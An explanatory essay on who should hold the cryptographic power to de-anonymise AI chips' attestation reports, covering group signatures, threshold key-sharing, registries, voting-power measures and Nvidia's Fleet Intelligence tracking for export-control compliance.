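# Who should hold the power to unmask an AI chip

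## What does it mean to unmask an AI chip?

AI chips are the specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies and governments train and run large AI models. An attestation is a signed report from such a chip about its identity, configuration, location or activity, which an outsider can check. A designer can make these reports anonymous, so that the signature proves that a genuine chip sent the report without showing which one. The designer can also keep a secret key that recovers the chip's identity from the signature. Using that key is called opening the signature, or unmasking the chip. Cryptographers can divide the key into opening shares, each useless alone, and hand them to different bodies, such as the chipmaker, a government and a court, though choosing those bodies is a political problem as much as a technical one.

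### Why ask a chip to report, and why refuse

Export control creates the most immediate demand for reports. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such controls rely on being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Officials have had no reliable way to learn where exported chips end up, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Smuggling was already under way when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which recommended building the means of enforcement into the chips.

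A treaty limiting AI development would create the same need among states, since each party would want to know where the others keep their large stocks of chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* (2026) describes two ways to find out. Inspectors can visit data centres and count the chips, which is possible almost immediately but requires physical access. Alternatively, the chips can confirm their location remotely, which reduces the need for visits but requires trustworthy hardware. The hardware requirement is harder to meet. Ansari rates the mechanisms that treaties most need, such as on-chip metering of computation, as the least mature of the 20 he surveys. As an alternative to signed reports, MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes tapping the network, which is intended to remove the need for chips that both sides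 trust.

Suppose every chip in a country reports once a day under its own name. Whoever collects the reports can count the chips and map their locations, and may be able to tell from changes in activity when a large training run begins. This would give a company's competitors commercial intelligence. For a state whose armed forces rely on the same data centres, it comes close to a target list. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal verification scheme as one that shows one actor that another is following the rules while the most important secrets of both stay secure. Anonymous reports are an attempt at this. The verifier would learn how many genuine chips are in permitted places and running permitted firmware, but would learn a chip's name only when something has gone wrong.

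### Present attestation names the chip

Chips on sale today reveal their identity at the start of a check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the procedure in a security analysis of the mode in which Nvidia's GPUs shield a customer's data from the machine's host. Nvidia gives each GPU a unique identity key, fused into the hardware, and a matching certificate. A verifier first fetches a chain of five certificates, including the one unique to that GPU, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them. The verifier then requests a report containing 64 records of measured components, such as firmware, and compares them with reference values from another Nvidia service. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also calls for accelerators that prove both their identity and their configuration to remote parties.

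*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for collecting performance data from GPUs in the field without exposing their users. It notes that Nvidia's H100 can sign such data with a key unique to the device. It also mentions, in one sentence, that anonymous attestation would be another option, but does not implement it.

No AI chip scheme with a divided opening key appears to be in use, and no proposal from 2026 appears to specify who would hold such a key. Who should hold it is therefore a design question, and the closest evidence on how such a key works comes from cryptography.

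### One report, from factory to owner

The relevant tool is the group signature, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. It lets any member of a group sign on behalf of the group. *SP2UBI* (2026) applies it to car insurance. The insurer can check that driving data came from an enrolled vehicle without learning which one, and a group manager holds a tracing key for cases of fraud or dispute. In an AI chip scheme, the members would be chips, and they would sign reports. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025) lists the standard operations, which are essentially joining, signing, verifying, opening and judging.

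A chip joins the group at the factory through a short exchange with the issuer, the party that admits chips, which would presumably be the manufacturer. The chip gets its own secret signing key, and the issuer adds an entry for it to a registration list. Putting the same key in every chip would be simpler and would make all chips indistinguishable, but it fails because once someone extracts the key from a single device and publishes it, nobody can tell real devices from fake ones (Camenisch, 2007, *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*).

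Months later, in a data centre abroad, the chip signs a statement, for example that it is inside its licensed area and running approved firmware. *Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices* (Ling, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes what the signature contains in ordinary schemes. The signer, here the chip, encrypts its identifying information so that only the opener can read it, and attaches a proof that it did the encryption properly.

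The verifier checks the signature against the issuer's public key. A valid signature shows only that some admitted chip signed the statement. The rest of the report may still identify the chip. If only one operator has a licence for an area, the location identifies that operator. The network address the report comes from can also identify the operator, so McDougall and colleagues route their data through Tor, which hides the sender's address. Camenisch adds that the computer hosting a security chip can always defeat the anonymity by attaching an identifier to each outgoing message. In practice, anonymity would need statements too vague to identify the operator, a delivery channel that doesn't reveal the sender, and a host that doesn't add identifiers.

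Suppose a report places a chip outside its licensed area. Enough share holders then combine their contributions to open the envelope, which gives them the chip's index on the registration list and a proof that this chip made the signature.

Anyone, including the operator under suspicion, can then check that proof. According to Quispe and colleagues, a sound scheme guarantees that nobody can pin a signature on an honest member who did not make it, that no signature can open to two different members, and that no member can produce a valid signature that the opener cannot trace. Between states that distrust each other, these guarantees may matter as much as the anonymity, because the accused side need not take the opener's word. But the proof shows only that the chip signed a statement about its location. If someone feeds the chip false location data, its signature on the false statement will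 still be valid.

What remains is to turn the index into an owner and a place, and for that someone has to consult the chip registry.

### Anonymous reports with no opener

A scheme can also have no opener, as in the most widespread one, which is used in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that attests to the state of the computer around it. An early design for the TPM relied on a trusted third party, the Privacy CA, which knew the permanent key of every valid TPM and certified a fresh temporary key each time a TPM needed to prove itself. The Privacy CA was in effect a single opener that nobody could supervise. Camenisch names two drawbacks of this design. The Privacy CA had to take part in every transaction, and the verifier could identify the device if the Privacy CA colluded with it or if the Privacy CA's records leaked.

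Direct anonymous attestation replaced it. Camenisch describes the method as a group signature without the ability to open, but with a way to detect rogue devices. Along with each signature the device reveals a value

N = ζ^f

where f is its secret key and ζ is a base number that the verifier may set. Computing f from N is infeasible. If a leaked key turns up on the internet, verifiers can compute the value that it would produce and reject any match. A device that signs twice with the same base also produces the same N twice, whereas under a new base its value changes and nobody can link it to the old one.

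For AI chips, this would let a verifier count how many different chips had reported in a month, such as October, without identifying any of them. The verifier would use one base for the whole month and count the distinct values. It could also, however, follow each unnamed chip through that month. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues write in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that manufacturers have put the method into millions of chips. They also describe Intel's variant, EPID, which can revoke a device based on one of its past signatures. Every device must from then on prove that it did not make that signature. The device that made it cannot do so, and the system excludes it without revealing which device it is.

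An AI chip scheme may not need an opener, since neither counting nor exclusion requires one. The case for an opening key rests on investigations in which an official is trying to find a diverted chip and whoever resold it. Exclusion does not help with that, particularly if the chip keeps computing after verifiers stop accepting its reports. The case is weaker wherever a count would be enough.

Dividing the key also protects nobody if the chip leaks its identity by another route. Camenisch and colleagues found that one proposed repair to the TPM standard would have let a subverted device hide information in a random-looking number inside its signatures, without the host noticing. A manufacturer that built AI chips to leak their identities this way could unmask them without needing the key-share holders.

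### Five powers in one key

Ling and colleagues complain that the traditional opener has too much power, since it can unmask anyone at will and no mechanism holds it to account. One response is to divide the key. But "holding the key", whole or divided, covers at least five separate powers, which a designer can give to different bodies.

One power is to request that the sealed envelope be opened. The envelope is inside the report, so a requester must first have the report. If the reports go only to the exporting government, only that government can start a case, even if the host state (the state where the chip operates) holds as many shares.

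Another is the power to approve. A share holder approves by contributing its share, but a body with no share, such as a court, may also have to agree. Cryptographers have separated approval from opening in some group signatures by adding an "admitter", who must release a particular message before the opener can trace its signers. Ling and colleagues find two flaws in this design. An opener and admitter who collude can open every signature, and once the admitter releases a message, the opener can identify every member who ever signed that same message. The second flaw would be serious for AI chips, because thousands of them may sign the same routine statement on the same day. Each statement would need something unique in it, such as a random number, so that releasing one did not expose all the chips.

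The power to approve an unmasking is different from the power to block one, though the two are easily confused. If any three of five shares are enough to unmask a chip, each holder can contribute to an unmasking, but no single holder can block it. Measuring these powers is a separate subject.

Another power is the power to learn the result. Whoever combines the contributions sees the chip's identity, but the other holders need not see it if the design sends every contribution to a single recipient. A state might well accept an opening by an international inspector but refuse the same opening if a rival could read the result. A body that reads enough results can also begin to reconstruct the map that anonymity was supposed to hide.

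The last of the five powers is the power to change the list of holders. Over time it is probably the strongest, since whoever can replace holders can obtain agreement to anything else. Someone not named in any agreement may also have this power. A chip encrypts its name for whatever opening key it carries, so if that key is stored in updatable firmware, whoever signs the firmware can replace it.

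Accountable tracing, which Ling and colleagues develop from earlier work by Markulf Kohlweiss and Ian Miers, limits the opener differently. When a member joins, the manager decides whether that member is traceable. The member cannot tell which option the manager chose, but the manager must later disclose it. An exporter could in principle make chips traceable only if they are bound for high-risk destinations. Ling and colleagues built their version to withstand quantum computers and describe it as still far from practical. Even a practical version would determine only which chips an opener can unmask, not who else must consent.

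### The registry

Opening a signature reveals an index, not the chip's owner. The issuer's registration list links the index to a particular chip, and the chip registry links the chip to its buyer, operator and licensed place. In Quispe and colleagues' scheme, the issuer can read and write the registration list, while the opener can only read it. CNAS notes that on-chip mechanisms would need some way to track who owns data-centre chips. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes assigning this tracking to an international non-profit body, which would receive a unique identifier for each AI chip when the manufacturer makes it.

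Whoever keeps the registry has considerable power without holding any share of the key. The keeper can in effect block an opening by refusing a lookup, and a slow answer may have the same effect if someone is moving the chip in the meantime. A false or stale entry is worse, because the wrong company would be accused even though the proof of opening would still pass every check. The proof ties the signature to the chip, not to the chip's owner. The keeper also learns the result of any opening that ends in a query to it, regardless of the rules for share holders.

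Giving every party a copy of the registry would remove most of this power, because no party could refuse another's lookup or see its queries. But a complete copy shows how many chips each owner has and where each chip is supposed to be, which is much of what the operators wanted to keep from the verifier. An exporting government may already have a good part of that list from its licence files. Anonymous reports would then hide from that government mainly what happens to a chip after delivery.

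## How can one tell who really controls an opening?

The keeper of the registry has a say in openings that rules about key shares don't cover. The rules can also mislead, since "any two of three holders" offers no protection against a holder who can give orders to one of the others and so effectively controls two shares. To tell who controls an opening, one has to start with what the rule guarantees mathematically and then ask who can get hold of which shares.

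### Thresholds

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet. This would take 462 padlocks, one for every possible group of five, and each scientist would need 252 keys, so Shamir uses a curve instead.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say

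y = 7 + 4x

and gives the holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two holders can redraw the line and read off the 7. One holder alone has a single point, and a line through that point can cross the axis anywhere. A real scheme does the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, which makes every possible key exactly as likely as before. For a threshold of three the line becomes a parabola, and in general a threshold of t needs a polynomial of degree t − 1.

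A t-of-n threshold means that any t of the n shares are enough to open, while t − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key. Any n − t + 1 holders form a blocking group, because if they all refuse, only t − 1 shares remain. Blocking takes three refusals in a 3-of-5 scheme and two in a 4-of-5 scheme, while in a 5-of-5 scheme every holder has a veto. A higher threshold protects better against abuse but makes obstruction easier. Shamir warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group of mutually suspicious people.

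Some invented numbers show the size of the trade-off. Suppose that an attacker obtains each of five shares with probability 0.1, independently of the others. In a 3-of-5 scheme a wrongful opening takes at least three shares, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086

where 10 is the number of ways to pick three shares out of five and 5 the number of ways to pick four. Suppose also that each holder fails to contribute to a justified opening with probability 0.1, because it refuses or has lost its share. The same sum then gives the chance of obstruction.

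| Threshold | Refusals needed to block | Chance of a wrongful opening | Chance that a justified opening fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Shamir proposes the balanced middle case, where n = 2t − 1, for guarding keys. With five shares and a threshold of three, the key stays recoverable and secret even if two shares are destroyed and a thief copies two of the remaining three. A designer who fears abuse more than obstruction could require four of the five shares, but about one justified opening in twelve would then fail.

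These figures hold only while the list of holders stays the same. Shamir's method allows new shares to be added without changing the old ones, as long as t stays the same. This is convenient when a new state joins a treaty, but going from a 3-of-5 scheme to a 3-of-7 scheme raises the number of refusals needed to block an opening from three to five. An existing holder would lose much of its blocking power even though it keeps its share. Removing a holder is harder because a departing state can keep a copy of its share. The others then have to draw a new curve through the same key and distribute new shares that don't work with the old one.

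### Dividing the opener and the issuer

Group signatures can use thresholds of this kind. *Short Threshold Dynamic Group Signatures* (Camenisch, Drijvers and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme that divides the opener's role among several bodies and the issuer's role among several others. Each role has its own threshold, so a designer could require two of three bodies to admit a chip and four of five other bodies to unmask one.

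The holders should never reassemble the key. In Shamir's example, three executives insert their cards into a machine that signs company cheques. The machine briefly rebuilds the whole signing key and then destroys it. If an AI chip scheme worked this way, whoever ran the machine could keep a copy of the key and open every report from then on. With threshold decryption, each holder instead applies its share to one encrypted report and passes on only the result, so agreeing to open that report does not let anyone open others.

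Dividing the issuer matters because an issuer acting alone can prevent the opener from identifying some chips. Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn write in *Fully Distributed Group Signatures* that a corrupt issuer can create bogus credentials that sign validly but lead to no known member. A chipmaker that alone admits chips could therefore block some openings years in advance by supplying a favoured customer with such chips, which no number of share holders could later unmask.

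Gennaro and colleagues let a group of servers admit members jointly, which they describe as technically much harder than dividing the opener. (Unlike Shamir's, their threshold t means that t + 1 servers must act.) Their protocol guarantees that a run either ends correctly or aborts, so a misbehaving server can still force a run to abort. If a factory used joint admission, outside bodies would have to take part in production, and one of them could hold up deliveries. Chipmakers would presumably resist this more than they would resist a divided opener, which doesn't affect their everyday work.

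### Effective control

A scheme might give one share each to the chipmaker, the exporting government and the host state, and require two shares to open a report. On paper, nobody can open a report alone, and any two holders can overrule the third. But if the exporting government can compel the chipmaker, it controls two shares and can open any report alone. It can also block any opening by refusing and making the chipmaker refuse, since two refusals are enough. The host state has a third of the shares but can neither open nor block anything on its own.

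The test is therefore effective control, meaning the shares an actor can use or obtain in practice, including by compulsion or theft. A government that commands a holder can make it contribute its share or refuse to. A thief who copies a share can use it towards an opening but can't stop the rightful holder from contributing, so theft adds only to the power to open. Sabotage adds only to the power to block. For each actor, one should count separately the shares it can bring to an opening and the shares it can withhold from one. An actor can open alone if the first count reaches t, and has a veto if the second reaches n − t + 1. The counts of different actors can add up to more than n, since two governments may both have power over the same company.

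One way to fix the 2-of-3 scheme is to require all three shares. The host state could then veto an opening, but so could the exporting government, which could use its veto to protect a favoured buyer.

Designers can choose rules more complex than a simple threshold. Shamir describes a company in which the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, and signing takes three shares. The president can then sign alone, while a vice-president needs one colleague. The full list of groups that can open is called the access structure. Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues note in *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures* that secret sharing can realise any such list, as long as adding a holder to a group that can open never stops it from opening. For over 30 years, the best general method for n holders needed shares whose size grew almost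 as fast as 2ⁿ, which would matter with a hundred holders but hardly with five or seven.

Suppose the host state names an auditor as a fourth holder, and the rule requires one holder from each side: the chipmaker or the exporting government, together with the host state or its auditor. No assignment of weights can express this rule. The combined weights of the chipmaker and the host state must reach the threshold, and so must those of the exporting government and the auditor, so the four weights must total at least twice the threshold. But the combined weights of the chipmaker and the exporting government must fall below the threshold, and so must those of the host state and the auditor, so the same four weights must total less than twice the threshold.

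The rule is still easy to build. The designer splits the key into two random numbers that add up to it, then gives one to both holders on the exporting side and the other to both holders on the host side. If the exporting government compels the chipmaker to hand over its number, it gets a second copy of the number it already has and still can't open anything without a holder from the host side. Unlike the 2-of-3 scheme, this one works even if the chipmaker is not independent of its government. However, either side can still block an opening if both of its holders refuse.

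Cryptography offers some help against the theft or sale of shares. Holders can replace their shares at regular intervals without changing the secret, as Shamir suggests, so that a thief cannot combine a share stolen one year with another stolen the next. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) addresses holders who sell their shares. If corrupt holders build a device that reconstructs the secret, an investigator with access to the device can trace it to at least one of them. But an investigator is unlikely to get that access if an intelligence service keeps the device in its own building. Neither method helps against a government that lawfully orders a holder to use its current share.

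### Two shares that fall together

The figure of 0.0086 for a 3-of-5 scheme holds only if the five shares are independent. NIST (2019), the American standards institute, says threshold schemes can meet their security goals even when an attacker has compromised some number of their components. That is true, but it doesn't address how hard each component was to compromise. A second share may take little extra work to obtain if its holder uses the same model of security device, rents space from the same cloud company or answers to the same ministry as the first.

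Suppose that two of the five shares always fall together, again with probability 0.1, while the other three remain independent. If the pair falls, the attacker needs at least one of the other three shares, and the chance of getting one is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If the pair holds, the attacker needs all three of the others, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Together this gives

0.1 × 0.271 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0271 + 0.0009 = 0.028

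The link between two holders makes a wrongful opening more than three times as likely, even though the written rule is the same and each share is as well guarded as before. If a third share falls with the pair, one success is enough for a wrongful opening, and the probability rises to 0.1. The initial 0.1 used in these calculations is a guess, and a government's decision to use a compelled share is not a random event, so the probabilities are less reliable than the comparison between them.

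Raising the threshold to 4 of 5 makes an opening harder to force but easier to block. An attacker then needs the pair and at least two of the other three shares, which has a probability of about 0.0028. But two refusals are enough to block an opening. If one party controls both shares in the pair, rather than the two only having a weakness in common, that party can now veto any opening.

### Counting decisive votes

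Political scientists have long measured voting power in bodies whose members have unequal votes. One of the standard measures is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. To calculate it, one lists every group of members that can carry a decision. A member's vote is decisive in a group if the decision would fail without that member. Each member's index is its share of all the decisive votes across these groups.

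In the 3-of-5 scheme with two merged shares, the four holders have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 3, so eight groups of holders can carry out an opening.

| Groups that can open | Combined weight | Whose vote is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| The merged holder and one other (3 groups) | 3 | Both members |
| The merged holder and two others (3 groups) | 4 | The merged holder |
| All four holders (1 group) | 5 | Nobody |
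| The three single holders (1 group) | 3 | All three |

The merged holder is decisive in six groups and each of the others in two, for a total of twelve decisive votes. The merged holder's index is therefore 6/12, or 50%, and each single holder's is 2/12, or 16.7%. Five independent holders would each have 20%, so the merger gives one actor half the voting power with two-fifths of the shares. In the 2-of-3 scheme with a compelled chipmaker, the exporting government has 100% and the host state 0%.

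The index is less reliable as a guide to vetoes. If the weights stay at 2, 1, 1 and 1 but the threshold rises from 3 to 4, only four groups can open. The merged holder is decisive in all four, and each of the others is decisive in two. The merged holder therefore has four of the ten decisive votes, so its index falls from 50% to 40% even though it has gained a veto. Counting the power to block and the power to open separately is more informative. At a threshold of 3, the merged holder can break six of the eight groups that could open by leaving them, and can complete six of the eight that could not by joining them. At a threshold of 4, it can break all four groups that could open but complete only four of the twelve that could not. A single percentage hides this difference, which a state that fears being unmasked and a state that fears being obstructed would read in opposite ways.

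The index also does not account for the holders' interests. It treats every combination of holders as equally likely, but an exporting government and its chipmaker will often want the same thing, and a suspected host state will usually want the opposite. Suppose the other two holders in a 3-of-5 scheme are an international agency and a court. If the exporting government and the chipmaker always agree to open and the host state always refuses, either the agency or the court can supply the last share. Those two alone then decide the outcome, though the index gives each of the five holders 20% of the power.

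Holders also bargain. A state with a veto might release its share only in return for something unrelated, such as export licences, and it can demand more the more the others want the opening. Even a holder with a low index can set its own terms if the rest are evenly divided. The index also assumes that someone has already proposed an opening, but in practice whoever receives the reports decides what is proposed. For an actual scheme, a negotiator would learn more from a plain list of the smallest groups that can open and the smallest groups that can block, with each holder and whoever can command it counted as one.

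### Separating approval from custody

Every scheme so far gives the power to approve an opening to those who hold the shares. This suits states better than a court, which can judge whether an opening is justified but may be poorly placed to run part of a decryption for each report. A court would be better suited to the role of admitter in what cryptographers call message-dependent opening. In *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2019), the admitter allows a message's signer to be identified by issuing a token for that message. The token doesn't identify the signer until the opener uses it.

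In an AI chip scheme, the mechanism would be two layers of encryption, one inside the other. It uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key and an authority can later produce the matching secret key. In Libert and Joye's *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, the signer encrypts its identity with the message as the public key, then encrypts the result again for the opener. The token is the secret key that matches the message. An admitter acting alone can't decrypt the outer layer, and an opener acting alone can't decrypt the inner one.

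It can be useful that one token exposes everyone who signed the same message, though Ling and colleagues count this as a flaw. Libert and Joye give the example of police who want to know who used a metro line during a certain interval. Under a threshold scheme, the openers would have to run their joint procedure once for every passenger, but here one token for that date and time is enough. The wording of the chips' reports would therefore determine which chips an approval exposes. If each chip includes a random number in its statement, a token exposes one chip. If the statement gives only the date and says that the chip is outside its licensed area, a token exposes every chip that reported being outside its area that day, and none that reported being inside. A court could thus approve something close to a search warrant for a class of reports without seeing any signatures.

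An approval of this kind is hard to withdraw. Emura and colleagues point out that the admitter can erase its secret once it has no more messages to approve, and the opener can still open signatures on every message approved earlier. A threshold holder who regrets helping with one case can refuse the next, but an admitter who regrets issuing a token cannot stop the opener from opening signatures on later reports with the same wording.

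The admitter also has to keep a secret key, so its role is not fully separate from custody. A thief could not identify anyone with that key alone, but the admitter and the opener could collude, so it still matters who effectively controls each of them. If the opener is a ministry and the admitter is a court that the same government can overrule, that government effectively controls both.

Dividing the opener's key as well would help, and should be possible in principle because the outer envelope uses ordinary public-key encryption. An opening would then require the agreement of the court and any three of five holders. If each of the six keys again has an independent risk of 0.1, the chance of a wrongful opening falls from 0.0086 to about 0.0009. The chance that a justified opening fails rises from 0.0086 to about 0.11, almost entirely because the court now has a veto.

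Work on making the admitter accountable is more recent. *On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Watanabe and Emura, 2026) defines a property that lets outsiders check that a token works for opening, and shows that three existing schemes have it. An agreement could then require the court to publish its tokens, and a host state could verify them without the opener's key. The host state would still not learn of a token that the court secretly passed to the opener.

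Two practical obstacles remain for chips. The security proofs of Emura and colleagues assume an honest set-up, including the generation of the opener's key, the admitter's key and every member's signing key. That is a large assumption between rival states, because a party that generated all the keys and kept copies could open every report on its own. A chip factory also adds members every day, but most designs assume a group whose membership never changes, according to *Dynamic Group Signatures with Message Dependent Opening and Non-Interactive Signing* (Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa, 2023), which proposes a design that new members can join.

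Signature size is unlikely to be an obstacle. The more compact scheme of Emura and colleagues needs 3,636 bits per signature, under half a kilobyte, but its security level is low by present standards. Libert and Joye's scheme needs 68 kilobytes for a group of a million members at a much higher security level, and a data centre could easily send that once a day for each chip.

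## Should the chipmaker hold a share?

An opening scheme has to involve the chipmaker, though a designer could leave out courts or international bodies. Only the chipmaker can install a signing key in a chip at the factory, and its sales records are the natural starting point for a chip registry. Two of the four main reasons for giving the company an opening share do not require one, even though a share looks like a small step for a company that has to take part anyway.

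### What the chipmaker brings

The chipmaker installs the keys, but a chip needs only the public half of the opening key, so the secret half never has to enter the factory.

The chipmaker also knows who bought what. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs. But these records are useful only after an opening, to match an index to an owner, and Nvidia could supply them without holding a share. They also may not identify the final buyer, because many Nvidia chips reach customers inside another company's servers. After reports that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips had turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking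 ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

Speed is a better argument for giving the chipmaker a share. Nvidia already runs an online service that checks signed evidence from its GPUs, so it could presumably apply its share to a report within minutes of a valid request. A ministry or a court might take weeks, and by then someone could have moved the chip.

The remaining argument is that a chipmaker would lose some customers if it unmasked them without good reason. Nvidia seems well aware of this. In August 2025 it declared that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", saying these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company's chief security officer made the same case in a blog post while Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about its H20 chip, according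 to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*.

How much customers can punish a chipmaker depends on whether they can buy elsewhere. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had started requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, who get preferred access to its chips, to adopt its monitoring software (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American partner of Nvidia with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approved for GPUs. Buyers who accept monitoring in return for chips would probably also tolerate an occasional unjustified unmasking, though Chinese buyers might not, because they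 can turn to Huawei.

### Issuer and sole opener

If the chipmaker issued the credentials and also held the whole opening key, nobody could easily catch it misusing either power. If independent holders opened a report from a chip with bogus credentials, they would find a valid signature but no name attached to it, which would point to the issuer or someone who had stolen the issuer's key. If the chipmaker held the whole opening key, only it would see this result. It could also open any report it obtained without leaving a trace, for instance to learn how fast a customer was expanding.

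A chipmaker could also make false accusations. The guarantee that nobody can pin a signature on an honest member holds only if nobody else knows that member's signing key. A chipmaker that generates the keys and loads them into the chips can keep copies. It can then sign a false report in the name of any chip, and opening the report will identify that chip with a valid proof.

Dividing the opening key doesn't protect against a forged report, because honest share holders would open it and accuse the wrong operator. Each chip would have to generate its own key internally, and outsiders would need some way to confirm that it does. Without both, an opening is a reason to inspect a site but doesn't prove an offence.

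### What Nvidia already learns

Nvidia is the nearest real case of a chipmaker that can say where its chips are, though it has no anonymous signatures to open. Its Fleet Intelligence service began as an optional tool for monitoring the health of GPUs. According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, the customer installs an open-source agent, a small program that streams data from the server and its GPUs to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the agent also has each GPU attest to its configuration with its device certificate, daily or on demand, and another Nvidia service returns a pass or a fail.

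Fleet Intelligence does not offer this check for the older Hopper generation. An operator that had sold its Hopper GPUs could in principle alter the agent, which runs on the operator's own server, so that it kept reporting them.

According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects a serial number and a unique identifier for each GPU. For each server, it collects a hostname, a public and a private internet address, and an identifier that survives reboots. It also takes recurring measurements such as clock speeds and memory use. Nvidia gives maintenance reasons for all of this, such as warranty claims for the serial number. But the same data show which chips a company has, roughly where they connect to the internet and how heavily they are used. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

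Press accounts disagree about whether Nvidia sees the data. Korea JoongAng Daily quotes a TechCrunch report that the software does not provide data directly to Nvidia, and Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. But Nvidia runs the service, which analyses the data to produce alerts and repair advice, so the data must reach its servers in readable form. Nvidia has effective control of the records, even if company rules limit what its staff may look at.

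Location is the weakest part. In the dashboard, customers themselves assign machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, so the recorded place is a label of the customer's choosing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had also developed a check based on network delay, which The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes. The software measures how long communication with Nvidia's servers takes and infers the location from that. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a reply arrives t milliseconds after the question, the distance d between chip and server satisfies

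d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t km

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 500 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 km away, so a reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip appear farther from the server by adding delay, but can't make it appear nearer. This holds only if the chip itself signs the timed reply, since otherwise another machine near Singapore could answer in its place.

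On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI hardware) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls.

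Under this wording, BIS asks the cloud company where its chips are, and the company answers with records from the service, such as the inventory list it can download. The government does not get a live feed. Nvidia has not given a start date or a method for checking location in the audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nor has it disclosed penalties for refusal, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. US export law also lets BIS inspect records that American exporters must keep and subpoena other records, so it could ask Nvidia for data that a cloud company had declined to hand over.

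Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Bloomberg's sources say US officials believe smugglers have brought more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors into China (Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). The tool probably covers very few of those smuggled chips, since a smuggler has no reason to install it. It can reveal a GPU's absence, if the GPU stops reporting when its registered owner should still have it.

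If anonymous reports replaced this system, Nvidia would know far less about its customers than it does now, even if it held an opening share. Its public statements leave some room for such a scheme. Nvidia said when it presented the software in December 2025 that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that the company has also said it doesn't install "secret tracking devices". The existence of an opening key need not be secret, and the key would not let anyone stop a chip or read the data on it. Nvidia could still object that hackers would try to steal the key, and that a chip built to report its location is tracking hardware. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory, might override these objections.

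### A seller that judges its buyers

A chipmaker may lose a customer if it exposes a diverted chip, so it has a reason not to investigate closely. The most awkward case for Nvidia is Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States and Singapore have investigated the company for more than a year over suspected diversion to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called his dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said that Nvidia had counted every one of its GPUs there. The investigations don't prove diversion, and Huang may be right, but his assurance comes from the company that sold the chips.

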